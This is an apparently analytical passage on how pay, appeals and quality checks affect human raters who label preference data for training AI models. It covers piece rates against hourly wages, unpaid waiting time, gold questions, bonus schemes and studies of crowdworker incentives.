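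If customers in the marketplace Filippas and colleagues studied were candid until their feedback became public, a vendor's reviewers should feel less pressure to be generous when scores are private and no future customer will see them. But a rater cannot take a private score to another vendor. An excellent record with one vendor may be no help with the next, so the rater has less reason to protect it.

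The main reward for a good score is more work. HumanSignal, which staffs projects for AI developers, tells contributors on its help page *Conduct & confidentiality* that consistent quality keeps them on projects and gets them invited to new ones. CrowdGen screens people before they start, and *If I don't pass qualification on my first try* explains that they usually get one attempt per project. Someone who fails can still try to qualify for other projects.

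Vendors differ most in how much they tell raters whose work falls short. In Appen's review tool, contributors can compare their original work with the reviewer's changes and leave a comment. HumanSignal has a formal appeals process and promises "Feedback, not silent removals" in *How we're different from other platforms*, which suggests that silent removals are not rare elsewhere.

The platform Outlier seems to be stricter. *Contributor Facing FAQs*, which appears to be a copy of its help text on an outside site, states that software scores the assessment tasks and that anyone who scores below the threshold cannot continue on the project. Outlier does not tell them which parts of their answers fell short or allow retakes. *Reddit Escalations*, a form that also appears to come from Outlier, states that people whose accounts Outlier has closed can appeal, but they must write to support and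 wait four days before taking the matter further.

Outlier says it withholds details to protect the integrity of the assessment. This is a fair concern, because failed applicants who knew exactly where they had gone wrong could pass the answers on. But a rater who doesn't know why she failed cannot improve, so this kind of score can only be used to select people. A vendor could keep its entrance test secret and still explain the mistakes raters make in ordinary work, where each item is new.

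It also matters who hears an appeal. On Connect, a site where researchers recruit survey participants, a rejection lowers the participant's quality score. CloudResearch's *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?* advises participants to start by writing to the researcher who rejected their work. That is quick, but it asks researchers to admit their own mistakes. The problem is worse for preference labels, because a reviewer and a rater can disagree without either being wrong. A rater who keeps losing such disagreements will probably start guessing what the reviewer would choose.

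Most of these descriptions come from the vendors. Fairwork (2025), an outside research project that grades working conditions, assessed Appen's site in Imus in the Philippines, where about 1,400 people labeled images and moderated content. They were employees and did not mainly compare model answers, so their conditions may differ from those of freelance raters. Fairwork collected 129 survey responses and interviewed 14 workers, and it does not present them as a representative sample.

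Workers at Appen had targets for both output and quality. One in five of those surveyed struggled to meet their targets, and supervisors reprimanded them when they failed. Repeated failure led to an improvement program, then warnings, and eventually dismissal. During Fairwork's assessment, Appen added a process to its code of conduct for contesting the quality audits that affect performance scores, and it gave dismissed workers five working days to appeal. Fairwork gave the company full marks for fair management. But one worker said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining, and workers who fear the same would benefit little from a right to appeal.

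A good score did not protect these workers from losing their income, either. Their contracts lasted only as long as the client's project, and if the client withdrew, Appen could send them home without pay until it found them another project. Nearly half of those surveyed had been there for three years or more, but workers who fear that their project may end soon have less reason to build a long-term reputation.

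Some projects also measured "tool time", the hours a worker spent actively submitting tasks. The software counted a worker as idle after two minutes without activity. One woman told Fairwork that she and her colleagues clicked one another's mice so that they could go to the toilet without missing the target, although the clicks produced no labels. Under the same rule, a preference rater who spent three minutes reading a source to check a model's claim could lose credit for the most useful part of the job, while a colleague who quickly picked the longer answer would have a perfect record.

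## Pay level and pay form in AI rating work

Vendors pay raters by the hour or by the task. Raters on a piece rate, a fixed sum for each completed task, earn more if they hurry. Raters on an hourly wage can work slowly without losing pay, so vendors have a reason to track their time, as Appen did with its tool time. Some of the work in 2025 and 2026 combined the two methods by paying an hourly wage but limiting the minutes that counted.

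### What raters earned in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of typical pay differ by a factor of more than three. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects listings from many platforms, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026. *AI Trainer Salary*, from Mercor, a company that supplies expert raters to AI labs, put the average at about $31 in early 2026. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from AWU-CWA, a union for Google's workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, reported a median wage of $15 among 160 US data workers surveyed between April and July 2025.

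The job board data are based on advertisements, so a listing for one lawyer can carry as much weight as one for hundreds of generalists. In the survey, each response came from an individual worker, most often an employee of a large vendor such as Telus or GlobalLogic. The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to reply. The $15 figure is probably closer to what a general rater in the United States earned, and the $50 figure is probably closer to what a platform offered a specialist.

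GlobalLogic hired raters to work on Google's AI products. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on an investigation by the Guardian, gives their wages as $16 to $21 an hour. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that "super raters", including writers and teachers, first earned $28 to $32 an hour to review and rewrite the answers of Google's chatbot. GlobalLogic later brought in new people through other contractors at $18 to $22.

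Google told the Guardian that its raters help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, some of these raters' judgments never trained a reward model, though their working terms still show what a contractor for a large AI company paid for human judgment.

The raters also had trouble comparing wages. Fortune (2025) reported on a labor complaint alleging that GlobalLogic illegally silenced workers over pay. A team leader said the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits.

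Experts can earn far more. In October 2026, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But a rater's field explains only part of the pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised pay across platforms in early December 2026 for roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category includes both surgeons and bookkeepers, so the two platforms may have been recruiting very different people. Even so, in a typical category the highest-paying platform advertised more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one.

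Academic researchers usually pay less than the specialist platforms. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) reports paying people on the survey site Prolific $12 an hour, and paying more when the work took longer than estimated so that the rate did not fall below $12. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports paying $16 an hour to 35 people who checked a language model's assessments of legal evidence. They took an average of 11 minutes per task, so each task cost about $3.

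Piece rates can be tiny where wages are low. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid Ukrainian workers $0.26 for each pair of news stories they compared, when the country's minimum wage was $1.12 an hour. Anyone who took less than about 14 minutes per pair therefore earned more than the minimum wage.

Raters' pay may fall from one project to the next. In November 2025, Mercor ended a large project for Meta and cut thousands of workers. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, some of them said the company then offered them similar work at $16 an hour, down from $21 on the first project.

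凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI to do their own jobs, describes Katya, a writer who clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, found it suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received a message inviting her to apply to Mercor, and she applied. Mercor used an AI to interview her and had her install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and she enjoyed the work. After two days the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Katya had been saving for the deposit on an apartment. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes' notice, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Raters who expect the work to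 disappear have good reason to keep going when they are tired, even though they are then unlikely to judge well.

### Unpaid hours

The posted rate overstates what many raters earn for their time. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 53 percent of workers received no pay for qualifying tests, and 26 percent received none for training, including 56 percent of independent contractors. About two thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent received pay when no tasks were available.

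The median respondent was paid for 29 hours a week. Someone who earned $15 an hour for that time and also waited eight hours without pay would average $11.76 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in poorer countries spent 34 percent of their working time unpaid. At that proportion, a posted rate of $15 comes to just under $10 per hour worked.

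Paying for training and tests would cost vendors little compared with the labels, and it might keep capable people from giving up before they start. CrossNews-UA paid $0.20 for each accepted item in the entrance exam. It also paid $0.15 for rejected work if the worker had left a comment that followed the instructions, which gave some protection to workers who had a good reason to disagree with the majority.

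Unpaid waiting can also encourage haste. One worker told the union that good tasks on Mechanical Turk "go really quick". When workers share a limited supply of tasks and earn a piece rate, a rater who spends ten minutes on one comparison may find the rest gone. Answerers on Google Answers competed to lock a question, but whoever locked it then had hours to answer. Even with a lock, a rater who depends on a steady supply has a reason to rush, because others can take the remaining tasks in the meantime.

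### What each form of pay rewards

Suppose a rater needs six minutes to compare two answers carefully and two minutes to make a careless choice that looks the same to the company. Hourly earnings under five arrangements would be:

| Pay | Careful rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|
| $1 a task | $10 | $30 |
| $2 a task | $20 | $60 |
| $15 an hour | $15 | $15 |
| $15 an hour, but no more than 5 paid minutes a task | $12.50 | $15 |
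| $15 an hour, but nothing for a task that takes over 5 minutes | $0 | $15 |

At $1 a task, a careful rater earns $10 an hour and a careless one earns $30. Doubling the piece rate widens the gap from $20 to $40, though the careless rater still earns three times as much. A company that raises its piece rate to get better labels therefore also raises the reward for rushing. Refusing to pay for careless labels would reduce that reward, but the company would have to catch two out of three to eliminate it.

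When raters are paid per task, each extra minute they spend on a task lowers their hourly pay by less than the minute before. At $1 per task, going from two minutes to three cuts hourly pay from $30 to $20, while going from five to six cuts it from $12 to $10. A fast rater therefore has to take a large pay cut to start checking sources, while a rater who already works slowly loses little by opening one more.

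A flat hourly wage lets raters take care without losing pay, but it doesn't ensure that they do, and it removes any reward for finishing. At $15 an hour, a careful label that takes six minutes costs the company $1.50. If the rater stretches the same comparison to twelve minutes, it costs $3. If the rater reads for two minutes and sits idle for four, the company pays $1.50 for a careless label.

The table's last two rows are based on what workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A Telus worker described reviewing videos under an "average estimated time". If the estimate was five minutes and the review took ten, the worker was paid for five, which halved the hourly rate. Pay is therefore hourly up to the estimate, and a review that runs longer earns a fixed piece rate. A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing to anyone who had not finished.

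On some Outlier tasks, people had two hours to get a model to misbehave. According to the same worker, those who failed earned nothing. A rater paid this way does best by repeating a trick that has worked before. The company might learn more about its model from a new line of attack, but the rater bears the whole risk that it fails.

In the survey, 69 percent of respondents had to meet average times, and more than half of these thought the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A third said they skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason. The company may then collect fewer judgments of the answers that take longest to check, or leave them to the raters most willing to guess.

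### Paying for what can be counted

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general form of this problem in 1991, in what economists call the multitask model. A worker divides effort among several parts of a job, and the employer can measure some parts better than others. If pay depends heavily on the part the employer can measure, the worker loses more pay for each hour spent on anything else, and so shifts effort away from the unmeasured part. A common example is a teacher who is paid by test scores and stops teaching what the test leaves out. If the unmeasured part matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage instead of rewarding the part it can measure.

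Paying raters per label rewards them for the number of labels they produce but not for care. The argument for hourly pay is therefore strong if careless labels do serious harm, and weaker if the company has enough labels for the errors to average out. Buying more labels does not average out errors that favor longer or tidier answers.

The case for a fixed wage also depends on raters taking some care without being paid specifically for it. Otherwise, a fixed wage would buy slow, careless labels. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers will do some of every part of the job without a reward, because a certain amount of work is not unpleasant. Some raters in the survey complained that time limits stopped them from working accurately, which suggests that at least some do want to get the answer right. But the survey relied on volunteers, who may care more than most raters.

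An hourly wage isn't really flat if raters can lose their jobs for working too slowly. A contractor on Google projects recalled a manager telling raters, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". A threat like that can have the same effect as a piece rate. To give raters the freedom to be careful, the company would have to relax the speed target as well as pay by the hour.

Another option is to base pay on what can be counted, such as the volume and variety of contributions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) describes such a scheme for people who supplied exam questions and answers for testing language models in many languages. Before bonuses, they earned $0.50 per pair for 300 to 500 pairs and $0.60 per pair for 501 to 800. The higher rate applied to every pair, so the 501st raised the total from $250 to $300.60. The rate reached $0.70 for the largest ordinary contributions. Covering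 one or two subjects added 5 percent, and covering more than two added 10 percent. The formula did not reward accuracy, so the researchers had to secure it in some other way.

The pay schedule also limits volume. Above 2,000 pairs, another thousand earned only $50, or $0.05 each, so few people had reason to continue. Contributors could choose co-authorship of the paper instead of money. Co-authors have a more lasting interest in the quality of the data because their names will appear on the paper.

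### More money and more work

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested how pay affects online work in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Watts described one of them in a talk reported by the Pennsylvania Gazette. He paid people to reorder shuffled traffic camera images recorded two seconds apart, which is quite hard when the cars are barely moving. Each set had a correct answer, which most preference comparisons lack, so the researchers could measure quality directly.

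In one experiment, people sorted sets at one of three pay levels and were not told that others earned more or less. The number of sets they sorted rose steadily with pay, but their accuracy did not measurably improve.

Mason and Watts explained this as anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by reference to another number just seen. At every pay level, people said the work was worth more than they were paid, and the amount they named rose with their pay. Those who earned more therefore felt no better treated than those who earned less. Reciprocity, which Chen and colleagues had hoped to see on Google Answers, has little effect if nobody feels that the pay is generous.

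Accounts of the experiment describe the extra pay differently, which affects how to interpret the result. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes it as a bonus promised for more accurate work, while Mason and Watts' own summary refers only to levels of compensation. If the extra pay did not depend on accuracy, the result is unsurprising, because selfish workers had nothing to gain from taking more care. If it did, the result is much worse for employers, because even paying for accuracy did not improve it.

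Comparing average accuracy can also mislead when people choose how much to do. Those who earn more stay longer, and fatigue may make their later work worse, which could hide a small gain in care at the start. According to Watts, people who were already doing badly responded to the money by turning in more mediocre work. An AI company that raised its piece rate could therefore end up with a larger share of labels from its worst raters. It could prevent this by capping the number of tasks per person, as Chen and colleagues did with their judges.

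The other experiment compared two forms of pay in a word puzzle. Some people earned money for each word they found, and others only for completing a whole puzzle. The second scheme, which Mason and Watts call a quota, produced better work for less money. A vendor could try something similar by paying for a comparison only after the rater had recorded a verdict on each factual claim in both answers. These verdicts would be harder to verify than found words, though, because a rater can tick "correct" beside a claim without checking it.

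Two later experiments on Mechanical Turk partly support the anchoring explanation. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* tested rewards that depended on performance. The size of the reward alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second reward was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller.

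Raters who have always earned $16 an hour may work as carefully as those who have always earned $21, but raters whose pay has just dropped from $21 to $16 may stop trying. The experiment changed a performance reward, not an hourly wage, so it does not show that Mercor's labels got worse. It does suggest that companies should worry more about cutting pay than about starting with a low rate. A raise might help for a while, but if people judge pay against the last payment they received, the new rate will soon seem normal.

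In another study, how people were paid had clearer effects than how much they were paid. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several pay schemes, using a difficult astronomy task. They found that financial incentives could trade quality for speed, the same trade-off as in the six-minute and two-minute example. In *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, people were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers.

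Higher pay could still make a rater more careful. People working for a few cents in a short experiment have little to lose, whereas someone who earns $30 an hour and could get only $15 elsewhere has a good reason to protect the job. But this encourages careful work only if the company can recognize careless work and would end the contract over it. Extra effort must also be able to improve the label. A rater who spends ten more minutes on a legal answer may find an invented court case, but one who spends ten more minutes comparing two birthday poems is unlikely to settle which is nicer.

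### Attracting better raters

In the experiments, as in the evidence from Google Answers and Mahalo, more money brought more participation or longer answers without a clear gain in quality.

Higher pay seems more promising as a way to recruit, as it was on Fenda. The rate may even matter more to raters than the price did to answerers on Google Answers, because a rater may receive the higher wage for months, while an extra $10 on Google Answers applied to a single question.

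But advertised rates do not show how much better the recruits are. Platforms offer more for harder work and scarcer qualifications, much as askers on Google Answers offered more for harder questions. Comparing a $300 rater with a $24 rater would mix the effect of pay with differences in the people and the tasks. A vendor could isolate the effect of pay by advertising the same job at two rates in similar cities and giving all applicants the same test.

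Recruiting experts is also wasteful if the company then treats them like everyone else. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a project had sought biology specialists, but that people with and without advanced degrees did the same work. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without it had marked down an answer. According to the survey report, Google raters could once pass a specialized answer to someone with more knowledge, but in late 2024 the company began encouraging them to judge the parts they understood. A higher rate may attract a cardiologist, but it will not improve the medical labels if someone else judges the heart questions or if she has only five minutes for each.

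Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied raters' pay and then measured the quality of the model trained on their labels. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied flat pay or time limits for people judging language models' answers.

A company could run a cheap first test by randomly offering some raters $15 an hour and others $30, and asking both groups to compare answers in which researchers had planted factual errors. In the earlier test of that kind, raters who expressed a preference chose the more accurate answer about 77 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 82 percent, the company would need about 1,000 judgments from each group, or somewhat more because each rater would supply several. At six minutes a judgment, 1,000 from each group would cost about $4,500 in wages. Adding a third group at $15 an hour with a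 strict five-minute limit would cost at most $1,250 more, and would show whether the time limit lowers accuracy more than the higher wage raises it.

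## Bonuses for passing hidden checks

A rater who earns $1 per comparison can triple her hourly pay by being careless, unless the company can tell careless labels from careful ones. One remedy is to hide checks among the ordinary tasks and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu and colleagues calculate how much such checks reveal and how much a company loses by relying on them. In a second paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues study gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer, and test them on paid raters.

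Both papers use the coin-flip model, in which a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. The company cannot see η, only the results of n checks, and it pays a base wage plus a bonus that depends on those results. The rater knows the rules and chooses η by weighing the bonus against the effort.

### Three ways to check a rater

In an expert review, an expert labels some of the rater's items again and the company counts how often the two agree. This works well if most people would choose the same answer, but it reveals little about close comparisons. In the example of noise and memory, 73 percent of careful people prefer answer A. If the expert and a careful rater each choose A with that probability, they agree only 61 percent of the time. A rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50 percent of the time. In general,

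P(agree) = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how strongly the expert and a careful rater lean the same way. It is 1 if they always choose the same answer and about 0.21 in the example.

Liu and colleagues estimated how many of each rater's items a company would need to review to separate careful raters from careless ones reasonably well. On three of their four sets of preference data, even the best possible test required 100 to 500 reviewed items per rater. The fourth, in which most comparisons had a clear winner, required far fewer. The figures are rough because, for most of the data, the researchers had to use AI models to estimate how people's preferences would split. A rater might label 1,000 items a week, and a company that pays experts to redo several hundred of them might as well have the experts do the labeling.

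The second method is to show the rater the same comparison twice and see whether she makes the same choice. This self-consistency check needs no expert or correct answer, and it does not penalize a careful rater for unusual tastes. The formula is the same, except that c becomes 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the probability that even a careful rater's second choice is no better than a coin flip.

In the researchers' comparison, repeated items usually detected carelessness with fewer checks than expert review, especially where most comparisons were close. But the repeat results came from a simulation. In their main calculations of what a company would gain, the researchers set δ at 0.02, meaning a careful rater repeats her choice 99 percent of the time. Even at 0.20, the highest value in a later robustness test, she would repeat it 90 percent of the time. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward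 Modeling*, people made the same choice only 68 percent of the time. If they were fully careful, δ was about 0.64. The test was small, so that figure is rough, but it is far above 0.02.

Whether a repeat test works better than expert review depends on why 73 percent of people choose A. If 73 raters in 100 always choose A and the other 27 always choose B, every careful rater passes a repeat test. If each rater wavers and chooses A 73 percent of the time, a careful rater repeats her choice only 61 percent of the time, and the repeat test is no better than expert review. Real raters are probably somewhere in between.

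Gold questions, the third method, work around the lack of a correct answer by using only items on which nearly everyone agrees. If careful people split evenly on a question, a rater's answer doesn't show whether they took care, and a bonus based on it rewards luck. Gold questions should also look like ordinary items, so that raters can't answer only the gold questions carefully and the rest at random.

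To find gold questions, Liu and colleagues have a reward model predict the share of people who would prefer each answer, and keep the comparisons with the most lopsided predictions. In the tenth of comparisons where predictions were most lopsided, they matched the recorded preference more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six datasets. Human experts can then remove doubtful comparisons. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since raters can more easily learn to recognize a small set.

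The two requirements are hard to meet together. The most certain comparisons are often the easiest, so a rater may get them right after a two-second glance. Passing an easy gold question therefore shows that a rater read something, but not that she checked any facts. The model doesn't include this kind of rater, because everyone in it either takes full care or guesses at random.

### Ninety raters on Prolific

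For the gold question paper, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. The base pay was apparently £1, with a £0.50 bonus for anyone who got both gold questions right. Liu and colleagues told everyone in the task description that the bonus depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions.

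Half of the participants got two ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half got the same questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons, chosen because they also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
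|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The two gaps differ by only 4 percentage points, and with seven comparisons per person, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points even if the groups were of the most favorable sizes.

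The instructions may also have confused raters. In the version printed in the paper, one instruction tells raters to select a response that explains how to humiliate a former partner on social media. A careful rater could fail that check by choosing the safer answer, which is what the task asks for.

People who did well on two questions also tended to do well on seven similar ones, which is useful for deciding whom to keep. But everyone was offered a bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether it made anyone more careful. A company that wants to know whether bonuses improve labels would need a third group that answers the same questions without a bonus.

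### A $10 bonus for 18 out of 20

The effect of a bonus on a rater's expected pay is easier to work out. Take a batch with 20 gold questions and a $10 bonus for at least 18 correct answers. A careful judgment matches the gold answer 95 percent of the time and a coin flip 50 percent of the time. A rater who is careful on 60 percent of items therefore matches

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

or 77 percent of the gold answers. The binomial formula then gives the chance of 18 or more matches. The last column shows what she would earn if the company instead paid $10 times the share of gold answers she matched.

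| Items judged carefully | Gold answers matched | Chance of passing | Average all-or-nothing bonus | Average proportional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 92% | $9.25 | $9.50 |
| 80% | 86% | 46% | $4.55 | $8.60 |
| 60% | 77% | 13% | $1.28 | $7.70 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.02% | $0.00 | $5.00 |

With the all-or-nothing bonus, a rater who is careful on every item earns about $8 more than one who is careful on 60 percent of them. With the proportional bonus, she earns only $1.80 more, and a rater who answers every item by coin flip still earns $5.

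Whether $8 is enough depends on how much other work is in the batch. If a careful comparison takes four minutes longer than a careless one and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, each careful comparison costs her $1. In a batch of 200 comparisons, she saves $80 of time by being careful on only 60 percent of them, far more than the $8 she loses. The bonus would have to be about $100 to outweigh that saving, and about $216 to make being careful on every comparison pay better than being careful on none.

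These sums apply to raters on a piece rate. A smaller bonus may be enough if the company pays by the hour or drops raters who fail the checks.

### What imperfect checks cost

A company that could see η would offer a fixed sum for the level of care it wanted. With checks, a rater's pay depends partly on luck, and even the fully careful rater in the example misses the bonus in about one batch out of 13. Most people dislike this risk, so the company has to offer more on average to get them to accept the job. Liu and colleagues define the loss from imperfect monitoring as the difference between what the company could achieve if it saw η and what it can achieve with n checks.

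The loss shrinks as the company adds checks, and it shrinks faster with a proportional bonus. For large n, it falls in proportion to

- 1 / √(I × n × log n) with an all-or-nothing bonus
- 1 / (I × n) with a proportional bonus

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much the result of one check reveals about η. Going from 20 checks to 80 cuts the loss by 75 percent with a proportional bonus, but only by about 59 percent with an all-or-nothing one. The researchers prove that no other payment rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1 / (I × n). The formulas leave out the constants needed to convert the loss into dollars, so they do not show which bonus is cheaper with only 20 checks.

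The all-or-nothing bonus does worse because raters adapt to it. If a rater kept the same level of care, adding checks would soon make her almost certain to pass. But she could then relax a little at low risk, and she will do so until relaxing further would lose her more in bonuses than it saves in effort. She therefore ends up fairly close to the pass mark, where luck still matters. If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, they could not relax by small amounts, and the loss from an all-or-nothing bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, as earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii had shown.

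With a proportional bonus, each check changes the rater's pay by the same small amount, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. But the bonus has to be much larger to give the same incentive. To make full care worth $8 more than 60 percent care, the company would have to pay about $2.21 for each gold answer matched. It would also have to cut the base pay by about $33 to keep a careful rater's average earnings the same. This cut is impossible if the base pay is less than $33, and it may be illegal where raters are entitled to a minimum wage. Liu and colleagues add that an all-or-nothing bonus gives the company clearer control over how much care raters take.

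The choice of check can matter more than the form of the bonus. For the checks in these papers,

I = c² / (1 − c² × η²)

A gold question that careful raters match 95 percent of the time has a c of 0.9. For a fully careful rater, I is then about 4.3, compared with about 0.047 for an expert review of the answers on noise and memory. One gold question therefore gives as much information about η as roughly 90 expert reviews. This assumes that the rater takes the same care over obvious comparisons as over close ones, which is doubtful.

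The loss comes entirely from raters' dislike of risk. If a rater cared only about her average pay, the company would lose nothing however few checks it made, as long as it could make the bonus large enough. Raters who do many small batches are closer to this case than raters whose income for the month depends on one result.

### When performance pay improves the work

The best experimental evidence on such bonuses comes from simpler tasks. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid people on Mechanical Turk $0.50 to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus.

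A third group got the extra $1 whatever they found, and also found 1.3 more mistakes. This conflicts with the experiments by Mason and Watts, in which higher pay increased the amount of work but not its quality. Ho and colleagues suggest that their workers feared rejection, and that a larger payment gave them more to lose. Consistent with this, people found about 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers promised to pay them if they found at least one. Raising flat pay may therefore improve work if people believe that the buyer checks it. But the conditional bonus achieved the same result at an average of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

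In a second task, people judged whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. The conditional bonus worked better than both the low flat payment and a flat payment of $1.50. It made no difference whether people learned of an unconditional extra dollar before or after accepting the job, so gratitude for a pleasant surprise does not seem to explain why higher pay helped.

The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact pass mark. On the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each extra dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Requiring workers to find 25 percent or 75 percent of the mistakes others had found gave similar results, but requiring them to find all of those mistakes did not clearly help, perhaps because some people gave up.

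Workers also did better when they did not know exactly how many mistakes they had to find. Those who had to find 25 percent of the mistakes other people found caught 1.9 more than those who had to find five, even though the two targets are the same when others find 20. A company might get more care by telling raters that they must do about as well as other careful raters than by announcing a pass mark of 18. But raters who fail may find a vague standard unfair.

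The bonuses worked on some tasks but had no clear effect when people transcribed handwriting or short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. In the handwriting task, people without a bonus already got 95 percent of the words right, so they had little room to improve. In the audio task they got only 75 percent right, but those who spent longer did no better, probably because they could not make out the words. In proofreading, by contrast, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found.

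Ho and colleagues call tasks like proofreading effort-responsive, meaning that more effort produces better work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reviews later research that supports the distinction. Early studies that found no effect of pay mostly used easy tasks, while studies of effort-responsive tasks found improvements. The paper also cites a finding that pay improved the work of moderately engaged workers but made little difference to the work of very engaged or very unengaged ones.

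Extra effort improves comparisons of model answers when there are facts to check, but much less when the choice is a matter of taste. Before offering a bonus, a company can follow the researchers' advice and run a small pilot at a fixed wage to see whether slower raters are more accurate. A pilot on very easy gold questions may show no benefit from extra time, as in the handwriting task, even though extra time would help a great deal on the company's harder comparisons.

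### Double or nothing

A bonus for correct answers gives raters a reason to guess when they are unsure. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a payment scheme that lets workers skip questions and makes it worthwhile to do so. In its example, a worker's reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of three gold questions she answers correctly, up to 80 cents. The reward stays the same for each question she skips and drops to zero if she gets any wrong.

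The company chooses a confidence threshold T. A correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker thinks she has a probability p of being right, answering multiplies her expected reward by p/T, so she gains by answering if p is greater than T and by skipping if p is less. Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that gives workers the right incentive to skip and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers to the gold questions are all wrong.

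With only two options, a threshold of one half would give raters no reason to skip, because even a guess is right half the time. A company collecting preference labels would need a higher threshold. At 0.75, the reward in the example would start at about 34 cents and rise by a third with each correct answer. Someone who guessed on all three gold questions would earn 10 cents on average, compared with 34 cents for skipping them all. If the company instead paid a fixed sum for each correct answer, with the same maximum of 80 cents, the guesser would earn 40 cents on average.

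The researchers tried the scheme on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, such as recognizing images and transcribing speech. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they answered. On the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers also combined several workers' answers by majority vote. The error rate of the combined answers was usually lower when workers could skip, often by half or more, and the total cost was about the same or less.

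But the comparison group had neither the skip button nor the double-or-nothing payment, so the experiment does not show how much the payment contributed. Perhaps workers would have skipped most of the same questions if the researchers had simply asked them to. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary because workers cannot be expected to fully understand a payment rule after only a few minutes with it.

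The rule is also harsh if a company uses many gold questions. With 20 in a batch, a careful rater who skips none and matches 95 percent of gold answers would get all 20 right in only 36 percent of batches and lose the whole reward in the rest. The scheme suits a handful of questions that careful people almost never get wrong.

Skipping causes another problem for preference data, since the rule assumes that each question has one correct answer. A rater who sees two equally good answers would skip the comparison, even though knowing they are equally good is useful. If the company discarded these items, its reward model would be trained mostly on comparisons with a clear winner and might exaggerate small differences in quality. The company could avoid this by recording skips as ties, but it would then need another way to tell real ties from skips by raters who did not want to read the answers.

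### Biases that pass the checks

All of these checks are designed to catch carelessness, but they do not catch a bias that the answer key shares. If a company uses a reward model to choose its gold questions, and the reward model favors long answers, the longer answer may be marked correct in many of them. A rater who always picks the longer answer would then earn the bonus, while a careful rater who chooses the shorter answer when it is more accurate could lose it. Human experts who check the gold questions can correct some of these errors, but only if they verify the facts.

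Repeated items are even easier to pass with a consistent bias. A rater who always chooses the more flattering answer, or the one with more bullet points, will agree with herself every time. She could score higher than a careful rater who changes her mind about a close comparison. Swapping the order of the answers would expose someone who always clicks on the first one, but not someone who follows a rule about style.

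A better check for these biases is a gold question in which the company has planted an error. It could take two good answers about noise and memory and change the result of one experiment in the longer, more confident one. The correct answer would then be certain, as required, but not obvious. In the earlier planted-error test, the raters who chose an answer were right about 77 percent of the time. If careful raters did no better on these questions, the company would need about ten times as many of them to measure care as precisely as it could with questions on which careful raters match the gold answer 95 percent of the time.

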